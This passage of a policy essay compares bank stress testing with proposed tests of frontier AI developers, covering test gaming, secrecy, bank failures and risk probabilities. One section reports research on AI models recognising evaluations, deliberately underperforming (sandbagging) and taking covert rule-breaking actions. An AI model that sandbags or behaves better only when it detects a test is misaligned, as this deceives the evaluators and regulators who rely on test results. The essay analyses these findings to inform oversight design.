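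Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the package, made ten objections in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025). He expected banks to buy assets whose risks the published models underestimate, and to make their balance sheets look safer just before the test. Every model improvement would have to wait for public review. He also expected banks to object only to whatever raised their capital requirements, which would make the test easier over time. According to Barr, the proposed changes to the credit, market and operational risk models would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or $115 billion. The Federal Reserve expected changes to its income model to offset most of this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the new income model relies partly on banks' own estimates.

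People also disagree about what counts as gaming. Guynn, in *Dynamism and Transparency in Stress Testing*, compares banks to drivers who do 74.9 miles an hour where the limit is 75, and argues that much so-called gaming is compliance. That argument is fair when the test measures the right thing. A bank that sells risky loans because the test penalises them has done what the regulator wanted. Gaming becomes a problem when the test misjudges a risk and banks can see the error.

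鲍 reports that the final rules of September 2026 stayed close to the proposals. One addition makes preparation harder, because banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks and the larger loss will count. The Federal Reserve expects the reforms to cut the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half. Averaging each bank's two latest results could alone achieve that, since the average changes by only half the difference between the newest result and the one it replaces. But a bank that makes its result look better than it should in one year will benefit for two years, though only half as much in each.

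There are early signs of the rigidity Barr predicted. When the Federal Reserve's board froze banks' buffers in February, he argued in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026) that the consultation process had already left the requirements out of date. Campbell (2026) reports in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the fall in banks' combined capital projected in June was the smallest since the Fed reformed the tests in 2020. That fits Barr's warning about weaker tests, but it does not show that banks gamed the June test.

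In the speech *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025), Barr would instead stop using the results to set capital requirements and would raise those requirements by ordinary regulation. The Federal Reserve would then have no legal reason to publish its models. An AI regulator would face a similar choice, because a developer has a stronger claim to see the test beforehand when failing it carries a heavier automatic penalty.

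### When secrecy helps

In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2020) worked out when a regulator should hide its model from banks. In their theory, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows how the risky asset would perform in a crisis, but the regulator has only a rough estimate. If the bank buys the risky asset and fails the test, it must switch to the safe one and bear a further cost, such as a fall in its share price.

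In their illustration, the safe asset always pays $1, while the risky one pays $2 in normal times and a smaller amount, ω, in a crisis. If p is the chance of a crisis and L is the harm to society when a crisis leaves the bank short of cash, the gains from choosing the risky asset are

*bank's gain = 2(1 − p) + pω − 1*

*society's gain = bank's gain − pL*

Suppose p is 20% and L is $3.50. Society then gains only if the asset would pay more than 50 cents in a crisis. A good asset that pays 80 cents in a crisis is worth 76 cents to the bank and 6 cents to society. A bad one that pays 20 cents is still worth 64 cents to the bank but costs society 6 cents. The regulator's model passes 80% of good assets and mistakenly passes 20% of bad ones.

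If the regulator reveals its estimates, the bank buys every asset that will pass, including the bad ones that the model misjudges. If the estimates are secret and failing costs the bank 50 cents, its expected gain from a bad asset is

*0.2 × 64 − 0.8 × 50 = −27.2 cents*

so it stays away. It still buys good assets, which have an expected gain of 50.8 cents. Secrecy works well here. But if failing costs the bank $4, even a good asset has an expected gain of

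*0.8 × 76 − 0.2 × 400 = −19.2 cents*

and the bank turns down an investment that would have benefited everyone.

The regulator can fix this by making the secret test easier. If the test passed 95% of good assets and 50% of bad ones, the cautious bank would buy the good assets and still avoid the bad ones. But a bank that loses only 50 cents by failing would expect to gain 7 cents from a bad asset, and would buy it. Leitner and Williams conclude that full secrecy is better than full disclosure if the regulator can freely set the pass mark, but that disclosure is better if very different banks must all meet the same mark.

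Frontier developers differ in this way. A failed test could threaten a company that sells little except AI, while a large technology company with other businesses could absorb the loss. So no general answer for AI follows from the theory. Separately, a regulator would have a security reason to hide the details of a mock theft.

Publishing a few examples is a compromise with its own risk. Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), a summary by the same two economists, warns that banks may crowd into the sample portfolios a regulator publishes to illustrate its models, because they know how those will score. A sample AI scenario could similarly lead every developer to adopt the same defence and overlook the same risks.

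### What banks have done

The clearest American example is the "macro hedge", a short-term contract that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. Barr recounts that some banks bought these contracts in the late 2010s. They were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. In a real downturn, they would have become too expensive to renew. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice.

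European banks had another opportunity to game the test, because they project their own losses and supervisors then check the figures. Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018), in *Modeling Your Stress Away*, compared the 2014 and 2016 tests. They estimated how much each bank's projected credit losses would have changed if it had kept its old models, allowing for changes in the riskiness of its loans. The banks whose losses would have risen most under the new scenarios reduced their projected losses most by changing their models. Banks improve their models for good reasons too, but it is hard to see why honest improvements would produce this pattern.

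Other evidence is more encouraging. Kok, Müller and colleagues found in *The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny in the EU-wide stress test* (2023) that banks in the 2016 test later reduced their credit risk relative to banks outside it. The effect was stronger where supervisors had been more intrusive. The study by Flannery and colleagues described earlier found no noticeable shift by American banks towards loans with low projected losses, though the Federal Reserve had not yet published its full models. Stress tests can therefore make banks safer even if some banks game them, and close supervision seems to help.

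### How a developer could do the same

A developer could do the equivalent of the macro hedge by putting defences in place only for the test. In the earlier example of an agent stealing model weights, the company failed because it took too long to stop the agent. It could have passed with the same slow response by halving its agents' outgoing network speed for the week of the test. The following week it could restore the speed and be as vulnerable as before.

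A developer could also prepare only the model or team being tested. If it chose which model to submit, it might spend months training that model to refuse the requests in a published scenario, while its staff used a less careful version internally. If it knew the scenario was a shutdown at night, it could put its best engineers on the night shift. A developer that could choose the date would avoid product launches and holidays, when a real attacker might prefer to strike. Developers could also inflate measures of effort, such as Mehta's testing hours.

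Lobbying might be the easiest way to game the test. A developer could object on technical grounds to each detail that makes a scenario difficult, and some of its objections would be right.

A company can prepare for a published scenario without gaming the test. If it trains every shift to withdraw a model, for example, its customers are safer. Examiners should ask whether the improvement lasts after the test and would also help in a different event.

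### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured it with 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Models have become much more capable since then.

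There is evidence that recognizing a test can change what a model does. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained the model o3 to reason about rules against deception before acting. Schoen and colleagues report in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) that its rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also reasoned more often that it was in a test. When the researchers varied this awareness experimentally, greater awareness reduced covert actions, so some of the improvement might disappear in real use.

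Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the safety document published with that model, describes a similar result. In about 13% of transcripts from automated behaviour tests, the model wrote that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed internal activity associated with this recognition, some kinds of bad behaviour became more common. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) reports that Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of that model because the model had mentioned being tested so often that Apollo expected to learn little without much more work.

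A model can also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, gave models an arithmetic test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% right when it had a reason to do well. It got 34% when it had read a document stating that a high score would lead developers to remove its arithmetic ability. The researchers planted that document, so the experiment shows a model can underperform when it has a reason to, but not how often models do so in ordinary tests.

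Deliberate underperformance is difficult to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, one team trained some of a group of five models to underperform, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. A little extra training on correct answers restored the underperforming models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been trained to underperform.

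### Which tests this undermines

The damage depends on how far a result rests on the model's own behaviour.

| What examiners test | How a model could distort the result |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse | It refuses more often in the test than in real use |
| Dangerous abilities | It scores below its true ability |
| Cheating or escape attempts | It behaves well while it detects a test |
| Protection of weights from human thieves | Very little, unless the company relies on AI to spot intruders |
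| Withdrawal of a model | Very little, although a drill may not reveal whether the model would resist |
| Ability to pay for harm | Not at all |

Underperformance could matter a great deal under the EU Code, where a developer's safeguards depend on measured abilities. In the earlier example, a model that solved 24-hour hacking challenges stayed below METR's 40-hour tier with a safety margin of 1.5 but not with a margin of 2. If the model had underperformed and its true level was 44 hours, only the larger margin would have placed it in that tier. But that margin would also unnecessarily restrict a model whose true level was 24 hours.

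A regulator that began with tests of security and shutdown would avoid most of this problem. It would still need to test models for dangerous abilities, because the consequences of a theft depend on what the stolen model can do. It should give less weight to a good result in those tests when the model shows signs of recognising that it is being tested.

### Remedies and their costs

Unannounced tests are the simplest way to stop a company from preparing one team. Suppose a developer has four equally long shifts and has trained only one of them well enough to pass. If it chooses the hour, it passes. If examiners arrive at three random times, the chance that they meet the trained shift every time is

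*(1/4)³ = 1/64*

or under 2%. The tests would interrupt real work, and a company tested on a public holiday could reasonably complain that a rival had an easier time on a Tuesday morning. Several tests a year would even out the luck but multiply the disruption.

Unannounced tests are less useful against a model, which can recognise a test from its content. Examiners would have to make the test closely resemble real work, perhaps using records of how customers use the model. That takes time and puts customers' privacy at risk.

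Secret variants would let a regulator publish the general scenario and still prevent memorised answers. It might announce that thieves will try to steal the weights, and prepare 12 versions with different entry points. If a developer has prepared for three of them and examiners pick two at random, the chance that it has prepared for both is

*3/12 × 2/11 = 1/22*

or about 5%. But some versions will be harder than others, so two equally secure companies could get different results. Giving everyone the same two versions at once would be fairer, but those versions could not remain secret afterwards. The Federal Reserve considered applying several market shocks, or applying shocks on several dates, and noted that this could make its test more complex and less predictable. Officials would also have to keep writing new versions.

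Using outside testers prevents a developer from grading itself, which the European bank results suggest is valuable. But the testers need access to the company's secrets, and each additional person with access could leak them. The regulator also needs to choose the versions they test from those that staff actually use, or the developer could still prepare a model specially for the testers. Qualified testers are scarce, and a small developer would find it harder to spare staff to help them.

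Examiners can check drill results against real incidents, which a company cannot rehearse. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to act on real warnings in 2026. If a developer with a record like that notices planted warnings within a day during drills, examiners should trust the drills less. They could also compare how often a model cheats in tests with how often monitors catch it cheating on real tasks. A much higher rate on real tasks would be a warning sign. But a company that finds and reports its incidents looks worse than one that misses or hides them, so the check is fair only if reporting is compulsory and examiners look for unreported cases.

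Penalties for misreporting address the information that examiners have to take from the company. If q is the chance of being caught and F is the fine, a company that cares only about money will lie when

*gain from lying > q × F*

If a developer had a 10% chance of being caught and faced the €600 million maximum fine from the earlier EU example, the expected fine would be €60 million. The law would then deter only lies worth less than that, and releasing a leading model a few months early could be worth much more. A regulator could also threaten to block releases, or make detection more likely by protecting employees who report lies. But harsh penalties can make staff less candid, because those who fear that an honest mistake will look like fraud may send every answer through a lawyer.

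Fines are of little use when the developer does not know that its model is underperforming on the test. The regulator could instead require developers to disclose any sign that a model can tell it is being tested, and apply a larger safety margin to models that show such signs. This would delay some harmless models and give developers a reason to train models not to mention tests. Such training could remove the visible signs without changing how the models behave when they detect a test, so examiners would need access to earlier versions of the model and its training records.

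## Does passing a scenario say anything about how likely a catastrophe is?

A developer could honestly pass an up-to-date test and still be quite likely to cause a catastrophe. The event in the scenario might be very rare, or the real danger might be one that nobody had written a scenario for. A regulator can learn something about risk from a pass, but usually less than the word "pass" suggests. Several European banks that passed stress tests in 2010 and 2011 later needed rescuing, some within months.

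### How a pass affects the total risk

The earlier formula for a firm's chance of failure covered every possible event. If the unlisted events, which officials have not thought of, get a term of their own, the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one developer is roughly

*P(A) × P(failure | A) + P(B) × P(failure | B) + … + P(unlisted) × P(failure | unlisted)*

A and B are events for which officials have written scenarios, and "failure" means the developer's defences fail and a catastrophe follows. Adding the terms is accurate enough when the chances are small, because two such events will rarely happen in the same year.

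Passing scenario A is evidence only about the probability of failure if A happens. A pass might make A slightly less likely if thieves avoid a company known to be well defended, but they could then attack another one.

Suppose the only listed event is a theft of model weights, with a 1% chance of happening each year, and that the unlisted events have a combined chance of 2%. At first the developer's defences would fail half the time in either case:

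*1% × 50% + 2% × 50% = 1.5%*

The developer then improves its security and passes the test, and its chance of failing in a theft drops to 5%:

*1% × 5% + 2% × 50% = 1.05%*

The risk from theft has fallen by nine-tenths, but the total risk has fallen by only three-tenths. Even a perfect defence against theft would leave a total risk of 1%.

Preparing for the test could also raise the chance of a catastrophe. If the developer took staff away from other safety work, and its failure rate in unlisted events rose to 75%, the total would be 0.05% + 1.5% = 1.55%, slightly more than before it improved its security.

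### What a pass reveals about the company

A regulator may also want to use the test to judge a developer it knows little about. Imagine 200 developers, half with strong defences and half with weak ones. If strong companies pass 95% of the time and weak ones 40%, then 95 strong companies and 40 weak ones pass. The chance that a company that passed is strong is

*95 ÷ (95 + 40) = 70%*

compared with 50% before the test. A failure is more informative. Only 5 strong companies fail, along with 60 weak ones, so the chance that a company that failed is strong is about 8%.

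The value of a pass depends on how often weak companies fail. If the scenario were so mild that 80% of weak companies passed, a pass would raise the chance that a company was strong only from 50% to 54%. With the original pass rates, a second pass on a different scenario would raise that chance from 70% to 85%. This assumes that weak companies that passed the first test are no more likely than other weak companies to pass the second. The assumption would fail if a company had prepared the same team for both tests.

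There are only about five frontier developers, too few to measure these pass rates directly. Examiners could estimate them roughly by secretly weakening a defence in a practice run and checking whether the company then failed.

### When a pass carries over to other events

So far "strong" has meant good at the test. Suppose that strong companies are also better at handling surprises, so that their defences fail in 20% of unlisted events while weak companies' fail in 80%. Before the test, the regulator would expect a failure rate of 50%. After a pass it would expect

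*0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 80% = 38%*

The estimated risk from unlisted events would fall from 1% to 0.76%, even though the test included none of them. But if success against thieves were unrelated to success in other emergencies, the estimate would stay at 1%.

Passing a scenario is most likely to mean better protection in other emergencies when the pass depends on defences that work in many of them. A company that can shut down a model within an hour, and has someone on duty at night with the authority to do so, is better prepared for theft by an employee, misuse by a customer and an agent that has escaped, although a shutdown cannot stop a copy that thieves have already taken. If practising for the theft scenario made shutdowns fast enough to cut the failure rate in unlisted events from 50% to 35%, the total risk in the first example would fall to 0.75%, half its starting level. Filtering out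 questions about one virus, or closing the route that the mock thieves used, would help much less with other dangers.

In a 2024 RAND exercise, teams playing terrorists planned biological attacks, and access to a language model made little difference to how viable their plans were. Carpenter and colleagues cite this as a reassuring result that may not carry over, asking whether the same teams would later have come up with a deadlier weapon or found other ways to do great harm with the model.

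Banks may need fewer scenarios than AI developers do. Barr (2023), in *Multiple Scenarios in Stress Testing*, suggested that fairly few could cover a wide range of outcomes, because banks have only a few kinds of business and the same few variables drive their losses. Capital is also an unusually broad defence, since it absorbs losses on both mortgages and office buildings. But it does not stop depositors from withdrawing their money, which matters in several of the cases below.

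### European banks that passed and then needed rescue

When a bank passes and later fails, the scenario may have left out what happened, or the examiners may have scored the bank wrongly. A bank can also fail because the test did not cover it.

In July 2010, European supervisors tested 91 banks. To pass, a bank had to have Tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' money, worth at least 6% of its risk-weighted assets at the end of the scenario. Seven banks failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion, according to the Committee of European Banking Supervisors' *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010).

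Allied Irish Banks (AIB) and Bank of Ireland both passed the 2010 test. RTÉ reported that Bank of Ireland had a ratio of 7.1% in the harshest scenario, and that AIB's pass assumed it would raise €7.4 billion by the end of the year. Both banks later needed further large bailouts, as The Irish Times' *Irish banks pass tests but markets unlikely to be moved* reported a year later, and Ireland itself also needed a bailout. In March 2011, the Central Bank of Ireland's *Capital and Liquidity Results Published for Banking Sector* set a capital requirement of €24 billion for four Irish banks, almost seven times the shortfall that the 2010 test had found in the whole of Europe.

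The main fault was in the scoring. Patrick Honohan, the governor of Ireland's central bank, said in a speech reported by ForexLive that the test had misjudged Irish banks' current and future losses. A state company, NAMA, was buying the banks' property loans at a discount, but by March 2010 it had fully valued only a handful. Honohan explains in *Major banking decisions in Ireland during the financial crisis* that the Irish authorities assumed the remaining loans would need discounts as large as the first batch. This was probably the assumption that he said in his speech had failed within months of the test. The scenario was also mild. In it, the EU economy did not grow in 2010 and shrank by 0.4% in 2011, whereas the actual economy had shrunk by 4.2% in 2009.

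Dexia, a French-Belgian bank, passed the 2011 test easily but was close to collapse less than 12 weeks after the results came out. According to FIRSTonline's *Dexia e le bugie degli stress test*, its capital ratio fell in the test from 12.1% to 10.4%, still more than double the new pass mark of 5%. The European Court of Auditors, which audits EU bodies, notes that Dexia ranked as the 13th safest of 91 banks. In October, Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to break it up and to guarantee up to €90 billion of its funding.

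The scenario was at fault here. Dexia held a lot of government debt, and the scenario assumed that no EU country would default. The European Banking Authority, which coordinated the test, told the auditors that it could not mark down government bonds without contradicting statements by the EU's own member states. The test also did not include a loss of funding.

The European Commission argued that the test was sound and that debt markets had worsened since July (Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011)). But the European Banking Authority had warned in its *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011) that a deeper debt crisis could make it harder for banks to borrow. Officials were not free to test that danger. A government that had publicly backed an AI developer might be just as reluctant to approve a scenario in which the developer was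 to blame.

The detailed results were more useful than the pass, because anyone who valued Dexia's published bond holdings at market prices could see that its capital was weak. Andrea Enria, the authority's chairman, nevertheless conceded that the test had not reassured markets, especially because of how it treated government debt (City A.M.'s *Regulator admits bank stress tests failed on sovereign debt*).

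Bankia, a Spanish bank with large property holdings, passed the same test with 5.4%. In May 2012 the government nationalised it, and the bank asked for €19 billion. It also changed its 2011 accounts from a profit of €309 million to a loss of €4.3 billion. Supervisors had tested it without first checking what its loans were worth. The European Banking Authority had only 15 people to review the figures for 91 banks in four months, and it could not question the banks directly. The American test of 2009 used more than 150 people for 19 banks.

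Similar problems appeared later at SNS Bank in the Netherlands and at Slovenia's two largest banks. The European Banking Authority objected that some of the rescues came after the test period, which ended in 2012. The objection is fair for the 2013 rescues, but not for Bankia. The authority also accepted that nobody had checked the quality of SNS Bank's assets before the test.

| Bank | Test result | What happened next | Main fault |
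|---|---|---|---|
| AIB and Bank of Ireland | Passed in 2010 | Further large bailouts | Scoring: the loans were worth less than examiners assumed |
| Dexia | Passed in 2011 with 10.4% | Broken up within months | Scenario: no government default and no loss of funding |
| Bankia | Passed in 2011 with 5.4% | Nationalised in 2012 | Scoring: nobody had checked the loans |
| SNS Bank | Passed in 2011 with 7% | Nationalised in 2013 | Scoring: property losses came to light later |
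| Silicon Valley Bank | Never tested by the Federal Reserve | Failed in March 2023 | Coverage, although the scenario would not have fitted either |

Of the 82 banks that passed in 2011, at least five needed rescuing by the end of 2013. A pass could still be informative, since the banks that failed the test may have done much worse. Dexia's result was accurate for the scenario tested, but the scenario missed the risk that mattered, whereas Bankia's result was wrong even for the scenario tested. An AI regulator could avoid Bankia's problem by inspecting a developer's defences itself, and AIB's by not counting improvements that the developer had only promised.

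### The American failures of 2023

After three large American banks failed in the spring of 2023, the question was whether the Federal Reserve had tested the right banks against the right event. One of them, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), had never taken a Federal Reserve stress test. SVB's assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021, but under rules relaxed in 2019 its first test was not due until 2024. The Federal Reserve calculated that the first test would have been in 2020 under the old rules.

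Signature Bank escaped most of the rules for large banks because it had no holding company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* (2023). First Republic had no holding company either (FDIC Office of Inspector General, 2023), so the Federal Reserve's test presumably did not cover it. First Republic's failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $15.6 billion.

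The stress test's coverage was therefore flawed, but testing SVB might not have helped. The bank lost money on bonds when interest rates rose, and the Federal Reserve's 2022 scenario assumed that rates on government bonds would fall. SVB's capital ratio at the end of 2022 was 12.1%, and would still have been 10.4% if the rules had counted its losses on the bonds it classed as available for sale. The bank failed because of a run. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. Feldberg (2024) discusses SVB in explaining why stress tests are not the right tool for every risk.

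A different measure might have caught the problem, depending on which version was used. Large banks must hold enough easily sold assets to cover 30 days of heavy withdrawals, and a score of 100% is a pass. In February 2023, SVB would have passed a reduced version of this rule with 102.5% and failed the full one with 82.6%. Neither version applied to SVB at the time.

Barr concluded that a single scenario cannot cover all the plausible risks to large banks. The Federal Reserve's guidelines require the scenario to include rising unemployment and falling house prices, and he pointed out that interest rates have usually fallen in those conditions. This requirement keeps the scenario severe, but it also makes it hard to test how banks would handle rising interest rates.

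Adding scenarios helps only if the test measures the relevant losses. The Federal Reserve had already tried an extra market shock with higher inflation, and banks generally did better under it than under the main shock. But that exercise did not measure unrealised losses from rising interest rates, the kind that hurt SVB.

The European Court of Auditors' *EU-wide stress tests for banks* (2019) found that the EU's 2018 test also excluded certain risky banks. A test for AI developers could easily miss a company the way US tests missed SVB, because a company that starts below the size threshold might build a frontier model before its first test is due.

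### The case for attaching probabilities

Critics of tests that assign no probabilities to their scenarios have a strong argument that a pass can give false assurance. The 2010 European report stated clearly that its results were not forecasts, but a depositor who hears that a bank has passed is unlikely to read that statement. The public, or a legislator deciding whether an AI developer needs more regulation, could also mistake a pass for a forecast that the developer is safe.

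Without probabilities, a regulator also cannot decide which weakness to fix first. Suppose two repairs cost the same and would prevent equally harmful events. One cuts the chance of failure in a theft from 50% to 5%, and the other cuts it in an act of sabotage from 80% to 10%. The test results favour the second repair, which brings the larger improvement. But if theft has a 1% chance each year and sabotage 0.1%, the repairs reduce the yearly risk by

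*theft: 1% × 45% = 0.45 percentage points*

*sabotage: 0.1% × 70% = 0.07 percentage points*

The first repair is worth more than six times as much. The regulator could see this without accurate probabilities, as long as it knew that theft was the more likely event.

In the "dark speculation" model of Carpenter and colleagues, underwriters estimate a probability for each scenario, partly because a probability can also calm exaggerated fears.

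### The case against invented probabilities

Opponents can reply that making up a number is worse than admitting the probability is unknown, because people will treat the number as knowledge. Much of the reasoning for this comes from Carpenter and colleagues themselves. When a company tests a new drug, doctors already know what liver damage looks like and need to find out how often the drug causes it. In frontier AI, nobody can list all the harmful events, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that probabilities then lose much of their meaning. On this view, the 2% for unlisted events in the first example has no basis, so it isn't an estimate at all.

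Estimates are also easy to adjust. Under the EU Code, a developer can make a risk look acceptable by changing one uncertain estimate in a chain. Similarly, when SVB failed its internal tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals, it changed its models' assumptions instead of fully dealing with the risks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*. Adding a probability to a stress test can also increase false assurance, as it did when economists put the chance of Fannie Mae's insolvency at "effectively zero".

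For these opponents, the point of a test is to find weaknesses and fix them, which can make banks safer even if nobody knows how likely a recession is. Barr describes how the Federal Reserve's 2018 test revealed that one bank was heavily exposed to a few trading partners, a problem the bank promptly addressed once supervisors raised it. The 2011 European test had a larger effect. Based on balance sheets at the end of 2010, 20 banks would have failed, with a shortfall of €26.8 billion. Banks raised about €50 billion by the end of April, partly to pass the test, and only eight failed.

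That is the best argument for stress tests, but their designers still need to consider likelihood. The €50 billion strengthened banks against the chosen scenario, while Dexia remained exposed to one officials had left out. Anyone who writes a scenario about theft rather than an asteroid strike has already made a judgment about probability, and it is better to state it openly.

### How far rough estimates can go

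A regulator can often avoid inventing a probability by asking how likely an event would have to be for a repair to be worthwhile. Suppose a repair costs $10 million a year and cuts the chance of failure in a theft by 45 percentage points, and that a failure would cause $20 billion of damage. The repair pays for itself if the yearly chance of the theft is above

*$10 million ÷ ($20 billion × 0.45) = 0.11%, or about 1 in 900*

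Officials could agree to order the repair even if some put the chance at 1% and others at 5%. They would have to argue about the number only if some of them thought it was close to 1 in 900.

This works less well for deciding whether a developer may release a much more capable model, because that decision depends on the total risk. In the first example, the total after a pass was 1.05%, assuming a 2% chance of an unlisted event. If the regulator knew only that this chance was between 0.2% and 5%, the total could be anywhere from 0.15% to 2.55%. The pass lowered the total by only 0.45 percentage points, much less than this 2.4-point range of uncertainty.

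Real incidents could narrow that range a little. After each serious incident, the regulator could check whether it resembled any existing scenario. If seven out of ten incidents resembled none, the regulator would have good reason to think its scenarios were missing most of the danger. Smaller incidents may be a poor guide to catastrophes, though.
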